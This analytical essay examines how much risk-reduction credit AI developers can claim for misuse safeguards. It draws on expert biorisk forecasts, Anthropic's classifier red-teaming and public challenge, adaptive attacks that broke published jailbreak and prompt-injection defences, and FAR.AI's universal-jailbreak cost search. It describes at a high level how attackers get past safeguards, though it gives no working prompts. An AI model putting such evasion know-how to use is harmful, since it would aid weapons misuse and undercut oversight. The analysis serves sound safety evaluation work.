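The safeguard condition can be read in two ways. If it means that companies have installed safeguards, however well they work, then a forecast of 0.4% includes the respondent's own guess at how often the safeguards fail. If it means that the safeguards work, the forecast describes what would happen if jailbreaks were no longer a problem. It is then evidence about how much AI help matters to an attacker, but not about whether a given company's safeguards can withhold that help.

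On the second reading, a developer still has to weight the credit by the probability that its safeguards are robust. If robust safeguards earn 89% credit, weak ones earn 10%, and the developer thinks either is equally likely, the credit to use in the estimate is about 50%. The developer can update the probability of robustness with red-team results, but not with more conditional forecasts.

The wording could also have made the credit too low. Respondents had assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make the virus. A respondent who took this literally might have thought these people would keep their skills after companies added safeguards, and so lowered the forecast only a little.

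On the first reading, the answer depends on how well the respondents understand attacks on AI models. Their reported expertise was in biosecurity and laboratory biology, which prepares them well to judge DNA screening but much less well to judge how long a classifier would withstand attacks. Direct evidence comes from a Scale AI study in which novices used LLMs to help with biology tasks on computers. Nearly 90% of them said the models' safeguards posed no meaningful barrier to getting dual-use information (information with both harmful and legitimate uses). This result is self-reported and the study involved no laboratory work, so it can't be used to set a figure for safeguard credit, but it is reason to doubt that safeguards work just because they are in place.

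### Forecasts that could be checked

Nobody can check the 2028 forecasts yet, but the institute's later survey included a question with a measurable answer. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several LLMs from mid-2025. Some of these models had their biosecurity safeguards removed, so the trial mostly measured what models could do without safeguards.

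Before the results came in, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the share of each group that would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Respondents expected LLMs to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Superforecasters came closest to the trial result, followed by the median biosecurity expert, and virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off. Parry and colleagues caution that the samples were small. This ordering held in more than 75% of their resampling runs, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant at the 5% level.

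The trial's success rates correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out a real benefit from LLMs.

Respondents overestimated how much unprotected models would help novices. If the estimate of unmitigated risk is too high, safeguards will seem to need more credit than they do. The respondents' answers don't show whether they would also misjudge safeguards. To find out, the institute could ask a similar panel to predict a red team's result, such as the hours needed to find a universal jailbreak, before the red team starts.

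Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents took a second survey after learning the results. On the risk of an outbreak, 26 of them lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median went from 0.3% to 0.2%. Learning that the forecast for the LLM group had been five times too high thus lowered the median risk forecast by a third. A change of that size could be reasonable, since respondents expected later models to be more useful, predicting that 7% of the LLM group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. It could also mean that people's views of biorisk depend on much besides the skills of novices. The range of risk forecasts narrowed considerably, perhaps partly because respondents had seen each other's answers as well as the result and moved towards the group.

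In the July study, the median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test. AI had done so by the time of the later survey, yet the median forecast was back at 0.3%. The respondents and the exact event were different, and some respondents may already have allowed for safeguards that companies had introduced. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat a conditional forecast as what experts will believe once the condition is met. The same caution applies to the 0.4% forecast for a world with safeguards, which is also conditional.

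Parry and colleagues also asked what respondents would conclude from a future trial with larger effects. If 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of participants succeeded, the median was 1.3%. These answers suggest a better method, in which experts judge only what novices' skills mean for society and a trial measures how safeguards change those skills. The trial could add a third group that used the same models with safeguards switched on. If half of the unprotected group and 10% of the protected group succeeded, straight-line interpolation between the experts' answers would give a risk of 1.3% without safeguards and about 0.4% with them. The safeguards' credit would be 90%.

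### Safeguards in the SaferAI models

For the cyber models they published in December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, and its co-authors broke each type of attack into parts and asked experts about the effect of AI on each part, rather than for an estimate of the total risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the procedure. Experts link levels of model capability to values for each parameter, such as the probability of completing a step of an attack. They give two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between, following the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a modified Delphi method. Each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval, which reflects the expert's uncertainty about the value, not its variation between attacks.

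The published estimates include no credit for safeguards, so they are closest to estimates of unmitigated risk. Anyone comparing them with a threshold has to account for safeguards separately.

The access probability that Murray and colleagues suggested as a factor should apply only to the risk that AI adds. In the influenza scenario, multiplying the whole 1.25% risk by a one-in-ten chance of access would give 0.125%, which is less than the 0.3% risk without AI. Applied only to the added risk, the factor gives a total of 0.3% plus 0.95% times the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If one attacker in ten gets it, the total is about 0.4%, the same as the median expert's forecast with both measures in place. If half do, which is roughly how often sophisticated attackers got past safeguards within ten attempts, the total is 0.78% and the credit is only 50%.

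Safeguards can also enter a risk model by accident. An expert estimating the effect of AI on a phishing campaign may have in mind a commercial chatbot that sometimes refuses to help, and so give a lower figure. Applying an access probability afterwards would count the refusals twice. The panel can catch this in the discussion step if the organisers tell it to imagine a model that answers everything.

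The larger problem is that modellers have little to check the estimates against. Anterola and colleagues point out that a cyber panel can draw on decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases, while a biorisk panel has almost no attempted modern attacks to study. They recommend training the panel in calibration and including specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as biosecurity. Cyber records help modellers estimate the frequency and cost of attacks, but they are a poor guide to safeguard credit in either field because breach reports describe attacks that succeeded, not those that a model's refusal prevented.

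SaferAI also used language models to simulate experts, which can estimate many more parameters than a human panel could. At a workshop summarised in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), some participants worried that there was little evidence that this works, although many wanted to test it. An earlier study found that simulated experts could give coherent and plausible estimates of cyber risks. But human panels also disagree with each other, so close agreement between simulated and human experts would not show that either estimate was right.

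## Anthropic's classifiers: fixed tests against paid and adaptive attackers

Risk estimates can also base a safeguard's credit on how well it withstands attacks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested its misuse classifiers with a fixed set of attacks, with paid red teamers and with members of the public, and has published the results. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model uses the rules to write many example requests and answers, and the classifiers learn from these. The classifier that checks answers runs while the model is writing and can stop it partway.

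### The fixed test

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used software to combine ten questions about chemical weapons with known and new jailbreak methods. They discarded prompts that didn't get a harmful answer even from a model without refusal training, and held out a set whose jailbreak methods weren't used to train the classifiers. The paper reports 5,681 held-out prompts, while Anthropic's blog post about the work (2025) describes a test with 10,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the prompts with refusal training alone, and to 4.4% with the classifiers added.

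If a developer took 4.4% as the share of risk that remains, refusal training and classifiers together would get 95.6% credit. An unmitigated risk of 1 in 100 a year would then fall to 4.4 in 10,000, more than four times a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

The grading was fairly strict, since an answer could count as harmful if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unprotected model's answer. But Sharma and colleagues chose the classifiers' cut-off scores to catch as many of their jailbreak prompts as possible, which would make the classifiers look more effective than they are if the test prompts were among them. And nobody rewrote a prompt after the classifiers blocked it, so the test can't show what a blocked attacker would do next.

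### Paid red teamers

Human attackers had already tested an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty and estimates that 183 actively took part. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got all ten answered. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

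The paid red teaming is much stronger evidence than the fixed test, but the prototype it tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which is too much for a commercial product. The version in the fixed test refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than Claude without classifiers, but the paid red teamers hadn't attacked it.

The target of ten out of ten also leaves out partial successes. Nine reports had answers to more than six of the questions at the half-detail standard, which comes close to a universal jailbreak in the usual sense. No report had more than five answers with the full detail of an unprotected model. The programmer Simon Willison criticised the target at the time, arguing that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

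Sharma and colleagues sketched what the results might mean for harm. They treated a weapons project as a series of steps and gave the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one, because the best red teamer got six detailed answers out of ten. At the other steps the attacker gets partial information. They concluded that the safeguards could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude for long projects, and called the model illustrative. The conclusion depends on what a partial answer is worth. If a project has ten steps and a detailed answer always suffices, the credit is:

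| Chance that a partial answer is enough for a step | Chance of completing all ten steps | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 11% | 89% |
| 80% | 43% | 57% |

The red-team programme didn't measure the values in the first column. The sketch also treats the steps as equally hard, although over 30 reports included a success on the red teamers' easiest question and only four included one on the hardest.

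Afterwards, the team replayed a random tenth of the red teamers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with the request classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Since only 16% of the prompts worked without safeguards, the credit for the full set is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 16, or 97%, rather than 99.5%. Refusal training alone removed only about an eighth of the successes, so most of the credit belongs to the classifiers. The sample includes the red teamers' failed attempts, so it doesn't represent an attacker who finds a working prompt and keeps using it.

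### The public challenge

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers. According to Anthropic's post, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

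The challenge was easier than real misuse in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by following the answer's instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in deployment it could have updated them after seeing an attack.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds how long the four successes took: at least 33 hours each, and 50 hours on average. These figures can go into the evasion-time method of Clymer and colleagues. In the earlier worked example, where people are willing to spend 30 days on average, credit is 1 − e^(−E/30) for E days of delay. Assuming eight hours of work a day, the same challenge supports very different values:

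| Way of counting | Hours of delay | Days | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time of the four who succeeded | 50 | 6 | 19% |
| All hours divided by the four successes | 925 | 116 | 98% |

The 19% figure leaves out the 335 people who didn't finish. The 98% figure is based on the assumption that a novice would have to repeat the work of a whole crowd, but in practice one person's jailbreak can spread to others. Participants spent about 11 hours each on average, so the challenge doesn't measure how many would have succeeded in 50 hours.

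Attackers also had more work to do after finding a jailbreak. Anthropic reports that people who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours of active effort for the eighth. If each of the other 92 answers in the worked example took three hours, 100 answers would take 326 hours, or 41 working days, and the credit would be 74%. For attacks that need many answers, the time per additional answer matters more than the time to the first jailbreak, but the challenge measured the time per additional answer on only eight questions.

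### Why Anthropic set no numerical target

Classifiers of this kind became part of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections in May 2025. ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is the company's standard for models that might help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. The safeguards report sets no number for this, because Anthropic considers the risk of such weapons too uncertain to quantify from solid real-world statistics. Instead, Anthropic committed to identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way.

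The argument is a stronger reason not to set a risk target than not to report credit. Anthropic could have stated a target in hours of red-team effort, since the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out when credit is calculated. But it would have had no principled way to choose the number of hours, because the credit required depends on the risk without safeguards, which it had not quantified.

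The report contains one figure from which credit can be inferred. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", a judgement based on the red-team results and on how quickly the company can respond. For someone who tries on a single random day, this implies 80% to 90% credit. For longer projects, the credit depends on whether the attacker can stockpile answers. If jailbreaks are available on random days in the worked example, a novice who can use only five answers a day has to wait for 20 days with a jailbreak. The credit is then over 90% if jailbreaks are available one day in five, and over 99% if they are available one day in ten. A novice who collects all the answers on the first day with a jailbreak loses little time, and the credit falls to about 12% and 23% respectively.

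Anthropic relies on jailbreaks being rare only for some kinds of threat. It assumes that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and says its protection is weaker where a little help is enough. The estimate also covers only publicly known jailbreaks and depends on the classifiers running. Anthropic expected outages to be rare, but its 2026 risk reports disclosed traffic that the classifiers had missed.

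This judgement rested partly on fixed tests. The release candidate blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the previous system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming. This comparison favours the newer system because red teamers had written those attacks against an early version of the classifiers and had not yet had the same chance to look for weaknesses in the new ones.

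A test of Anthropic's rapid response has the same limitation. Anthropic split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date and retrained its classifiers on variations of the earlier half. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though deployment could take days. This is good evidence that retraining stops attacks similar to known ones, but the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifiers and had no chance to adapt to the new ones.

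### The 2026 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, describes further red-team programmes and a redesigned system. The new classifiers judge an answer together with the request that led to it, and a cheap first check decides which conversations need a more expensive one. The final version refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems:

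| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| Answers judged together with requests | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, and the final version avoids the 2025 prototype's high refusal rate, but the counts are small. If the final version had been exactly as vulnerable per attempt as the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a rate as high as one such jailbreak per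 580 hours.

The zero for the two-stage version also covers only the bounty programme. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version with substantial effort and automated tools, and researchers reported automated attacks on deployed classifiers in 2026. Because attackers share jailbreaks, skilled attackers like these may matter more for a risk estimate than the average bounty hunter.

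### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Other defences have done far worse than Anthropic's once attackers could adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences with attacks designed for each one. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated methods that revise an attack based on the system's response, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for most of them.

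Two of the twelve, Circuit Breakers and RPO, protect against jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks succeeded against them 100% and 98% of the time. The other ten protect against prompt injection. One of these, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% in the retest. Seven others were all tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their credit can be calculated. Without any defence, a fixed attack succeeded against that model 30% of the time, and an adaptive search succeeded 100% of the time.

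| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Credit from fixed attack | Credit from adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 100% | 29% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 100% | 11% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 30% | 5% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 13% | 6% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 7% | 1% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 7% | 10% |

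No single discount converts a safeguard's credit against fixed attacks into its credit against adaptive ones. PIGuard and MELON both look perfect against the fixed attack, but under adaptive attack one has almost three times as much credit as the other. Model Armor has little credit against the fixed attack, and that credit does not fall under adaptive attack. The figures for Protect AI are approximate because Nasr and colleagues left some tasks out of that test.

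The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. A useless defence added to GPT-5 Mini would therefore have received a perfect score if tested only with the fixed attack.

These results don't transfer directly to Anthropic's classifiers, which weren't among the twelve. Three of the four filters in the study are much smaller models, and the search used the filters' confidence scores, which a company need not show its customers. Successful searches needed few queries, with medians from 13 to 110 depending on the model and defence. Against Anthropic's final version, red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, though their task was harder than a single injection because they had to get detailed answers to more than five questions.

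Nasr and colleagues' argument that failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove it is robust does carry over. Their automated search broke 69% of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and software attacked, while the people collectively broke all 29. Fixed tests are still used on the newest models. In July 2026 the safety organisation FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, which has later classifiers, but its *AI Security Leaderboard* excludes attacks that search for weaknesses by adapting to the model's answers.

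### One attempt and fifty

Many public results state the chance of success in one attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by a company that tests AI models, lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon at 6.2% for biological misuse in November 2026. This is the chance that a jailbreak attempt gets past the model's safeguards. If p is the chance per attempt and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

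1 − (1 − p)^n

For Gemini 4 Neon and two OpenAI models on the same benchmark, this gives:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 47% | 96% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 29% | 81% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 25% | 77% |

A developer who read 6.2% as the share of risk that remains would claim 93.8% credit. But an attacker who needs one answer and makes 50 independent attempts would have about a 96% chance of getting it, so the credit would be 4%. To keep that chance below 1%, the safeguards would have to let through no more than 1 attempt in 5,000.

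But real attempts aren't independent, so the 96% may be too high or too low. Suppose that 6.2% of jailbreak methods always work on a model and the others never do. Someone who tries the same method 50 times still has a 6.2% chance, while someone who tries 50 different methods has a 96% chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer than 50 attempts.

Gray Swan also publishes figures from its public red-teaming competitions, where success was unevenly distributed. In one set, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded, but only 1,179 people (26%) succeeded at least once. If everyone had made the average of over 1,200 attempts, each with an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once. Some of the others may have stopped after a few tries, so differences in skill may be only part of the explanation. Those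 who succeeded averaged 133 successes each, which suggests that they reused methods that worked.

A single success rate therefore can't describe every attacker. An estimate needs at least the share of attackers who would find a working method and the number of others who would get it from them. For the remaining attackers, a low success rate per attempt may be accurate, and the safeguards deserve a lot of credit.

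### Whether jailbroken answers are still useful

A developer can reply that a successful jailbreak doesn't give an attacker the model's full capabilities. Jailbreaks often make answers worse, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. If the loss is large, safeguards deserve some credit even when they fail.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* measures how much two jailbreaks reduce Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Each question has four answer options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. The difference between the two matters most, because attackers will prefer the jailbreak that degrades the model least. According to the paper, attackers can probably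 develop new jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's abilities.

The answers from the 2025 public challenge are weaker evidence. A grader scored them by how many key details they contained. Across all eight questions, passing jailbreak answers earned about 69% of the total points earned by an unprotected model's answers. But participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score, so their answers cluster just above it. On one question, the jailbreak answers scored higher on average than the unprotected model's. Anthropic acknowledges that stopping early probably explains much of the gap.

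The most direct test is a small trial in the same report. Twenty-four people with a science or engineering background but no biology experience spent up to 16 hours planning how to obtain an infectious virus, and biosecurity specialists graded the plans. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a jailbreak an expert had found. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems.

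With eight people in a group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it is weaker evidence than a literal reading implies for giving nearly full credit on this task even after a successful jailbreak. The participants also used one ready-made jailbreak that they couldn't improve, while a skilled attacker could look for a better one. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade the model as much.

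These measurements also don't show how the tax changes as models improve, because the accuracy figures come from a single model. A more capable model might handle awkwardly worded requests better and lose less accuracy. Even if every model lost half its usefulness, a jailbroken new model could still help an attacker more than an unprotected older one if it started out more than twice as useful. Developers should therefore measure the tax again for each model, using the best jailbreak their red team can find.

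A developer that takes credit for the tax can also count the same loss twice. In Anthropic's red-team programmes, an answer counts as a success only if it scores at least half as well as an unprotected model's, so the success rate already leaves out jailbreaks that ruin the answers. Suppose half of attackers get answers that meet this standard, and those answers are on average 70% as useful as unprotected ones. The credit is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%. If the developer instead used an average usefulness of 40%, measured across all jailbreaks including those that failed the standard, it would claim 80%.

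## xAI's answer-rate limit and the cost of finding a jailbreak

Unlike Anthropic, xAI (2025), which develops the Grok models, set a numerical limit on how often its safeguards may fail. Its *Risk Management Framework*, published in August 2025, made deployment conditional on "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The queries came from an internal benchmark of benign and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which xAI built with SecureBio.

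### What the limit covered

The limit applied only to biological and chemical weapons. For cyber attacks, xAI relied on training and instructing its models to decline requests with clear criminal intent, because outside assessors had found the models less able than human professionals. xAI judged that its models didn't substantially raise the risk from nuclear and radiological material.

If an unprotected model answered every restricted query, a 5% answer rate would seem to justify 95% credit. That credit would meet a threshold of 1 in 10,000 only if the unmitigated risk were 1 in 500 or less. A low average answer rate can also hide a high rate on one topic. xAI listed five critical steps towards a weapon, from planning to laboratory methods, and restricts its models' help with them. If the benchmark's restricted queries were spread evenly over these steps, a model could answer almost a quarter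 of the queries about one step and still pass, provided it refused all queries about the other four.

xAI also didn't specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices. The version on the forum LessWrong adds that xAI didn't say whether it had met the limit, and that meeting it would be little evidence of safety.

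The limit lasted less than a year. xAI (2025) repeated it word for word in a revised framework in December, but lowered the level of harm it focused on from more than 100 deaths to death or serious injury of more than 50 people, the level in California's SB 53. This suggests that xAI had not derived the 1 in 20 limit from a level of harm.

The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 has no answer-rate limit. xAI (2026) weighs the scale and probability of harm, the sufficiency of its safeguards and a safety margin, and makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It publishes no number for the residual risk it would accept. The credit for safeguards previously rested on a weak measurement, and outsiders can now only infer how much xAI gives them.

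### What the Grok model cards report

When xAI releases a model, it publishes a model card with test results. The cards use a broader set of harmful requests than the 1-in-20 limit did, and the set of jailbreaks changes over time, so the results are only roughly comparable. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day as the original framework, reports that the model refused almost all harmful queries once xAI had added its safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports an answer rate of 0%. The table shows later results from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

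| Model | Harmful requests answered without an attack | Answered under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 5% to 7% | 0% to 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 0% to 2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.1% | 0.73% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.93% | 0.04%, 1.0% and 3.9% on three test sets |

Grok 4.1 answered more requests without an attack than with one. A likely reason is that the jailbreaks tested were familiar and made the requests easier to recognise. If so, the low answer rates are weak evidence of how the model would respond to other jailbreaks.

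For restricted biology and chemistry, the figures most comparable to the old limit are the miss rates of the filter that screens requests to Grok 4.1. The filter missed 3% of biology requests and no chemistry requests. When the testers added a prompt injection, it missed 20% of biology requests and 12% of chemistry requests. The model can still refuse requests that the filter misses, but it would have had to refuse more than three quarters of the missed biology requests in the injection test to keep the biology answer rate under 5%.

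xAI reports that Grok 4.6 refused 100% of dangerous biology and chemistry queries on its internal sets. In a test by LatchBio, a biology software company, the same model refused 59.2% of red-team tasks, according to xAI. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* explains that the red-team requests were disguised, and that the refusals came mainly from the model itself and not from input classifiers. Grok 4.6 was the only model in the test that both refused more than half of the red-team tasks and completed more than half of the routine ones, so other models have the same difficulty. A developer who took credit from the internal sets would claim 100%, and one who took it from the disguised tasks would claim about 59%.

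### Searching for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* instead measures how hard it is to find one attack that works reliably. FAR.AI combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attack variants. Software picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

The variants had to extract answers to 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the goals are requests for specific technical content, and the other half state a harmful intention openly. FAR.AI first tried each variant on eight goals per domain, kept those that worked on at least half, and repeated the step with 24 new goals. It then ran the remaining variants on all 72 goals. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the goals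 in one domain.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert-built variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Someone who picked variants at random would need to try about 16 on Grok 4.5 to find a universal jailbreak, while one or two of the expert's variants would usually be enough. FAR.AI built the expert set without tuning it to any model, so an expert who focused on one model might do better.

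These results are compatible with very low average answer rates. A jailbreak that works on 75% of the goals in one of five domains works on 15% of all goals. If 48 of every 1,000 attacks were universal jailbreaks of this kind and the rest failed completely, the average compliance rate would be 0.72%, about what xAI reports for Grok 4.5 under attack. An attacker can keep the 48 that work and discard the rest, but the average counts every attack equally.

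The answer rate without jailbreaks is an even poorer guide. FAR.AI put each goal to each model ten times with no attack, and counted the goal as answered if any attempt succeeded. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 goals, or 4.2%, which would have met a limit of 1 in 20. It answered one of the 144 biology and chemistry goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one goal in all, yet FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

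xAI may also have tested a better-protected configuration than the one FAR.AI attacked. Its biology and chemistry results for Grok 4.5 come from a test with every safeguard switched on, while the card says only that the model "may be" augmented with input filters.

FAR.AI turned its test into a Minimal Standard, which requires that no known or easily found variant of these jailbreaks reliably extracts help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber attacks. Unlike an answer-rate limit, the standard judges a model by its worst result. FAR.AI says a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but a model that fails it lacks defences that other developers already use. Failing is therefore good evidence that a safeguard deserves little credit, but passing is much weaker evidence that it deserves a lot.

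### How FAR.AI estimates the cost

To compare domains, FAR.AI models an attacker who takes variants in random order and stops at the first one that proves reliable. The attacker tests each variant on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Variants that pass go through a longer test, 103 requests in total. With that many, a variant that works 75% of the time has only a 5% chance of being accepted as better than that, while one that works 85% of the time has an 80% chance. The cost is roughly:

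cost = price per request × requests per variant × variants tried × redundancy

The last factor corrects for near-duplicates. If ten successful variants all rely on the same idea, the attacker has only one weakness to find, which takes longer than finding any one of ten separate weaknesses.

For example, suppose each request costs 2 cents and one variant in ten passes the short test. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per variant, which cost 35 cents. If one variant in 50 is reliable, the search costs $17.50, and a redundancy factor of two doubles that to $35.

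| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

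The models' ranking by jailbreak cost is more robust than the dollar estimates. An attacker who skips the short test would pay $719 instead of $102 for a chemistry jailbreak on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest model to jailbreak, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest, in every variation FAR.AI tried.

The prices also apply only to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. They cover the charges for queries but not the work of collecting techniques, writing the software or recognising a good answer. For someone without the tools, FAR.AI treats the figures only as a way to compare models. The prices can also be too high, because a skilled attacker would need fewer tries than a random search, and someone who is given a finished jailbreak pays nothing.

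### Why "none found" gives only a lower bound

When no variant works, the formula would give an infinite cost. FAR.AI instead uses the rule of thumb that if a search finds nothing, one can be 95% confident that the expected number of successes in a search of that size is below about three. If 1,000 random variants all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share that work is therefore about 3 in 1,000. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if the sample is representative, up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist among them without contradicting the result.

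The $14,200 bound is the cost of the search divided by three successes, so it depends on how much FAR.AI searched. If FAR.AI had tested ten times as many variants and still found nothing, the bound would be about ten times as high for the same model. The bound is also the same for Claude Fable 5 and for Grok 4.5's biology safeguards, so it can't show which is stronger.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to an attacker who searches at random within FAR.AI's set of techniques. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run at this scale, but notes that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. A bound from static attacks is therefore least informative for models with no other evidence against them.

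To see what the prices mean for credit, suppose attackers' budgets follow an exponential distribution, like the time they were willing to spend in the earlier worked example. Suppose also that an attacker who can't afford a jailbreak gets no help, and that one who can gets all of it. The credit is then:

| Cost of a universal jailbreak | Average budget $1,000 | Average budget $10,000 | Average budget $100,000 |
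|---|---|---|---|
| $58 | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| $278 | 24% | 3% | 0.3% |
| $14,200 | over 99.9% | 76% | 13% |

For the two weaker models, the credit is small at every budget, and errors in FAR.AI's prices would hardly matter. For the stronger models, the last row shows the least credit that the static test supports, which ranges from almost complete to slight depending on who the attackers are. For a criminal group with $100,000 to spend, $14,200 would be a modest expense.

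### What the grader missed

FAR.AI used software to grade the answers, then had its red-teamers label 600 of them by hand. The software wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks. The misses matter because a variant has to pass on 75% of the goals. If the misses were spread evenly, a variant that truly worked on 90% of the goals would score only about 69% and fail.

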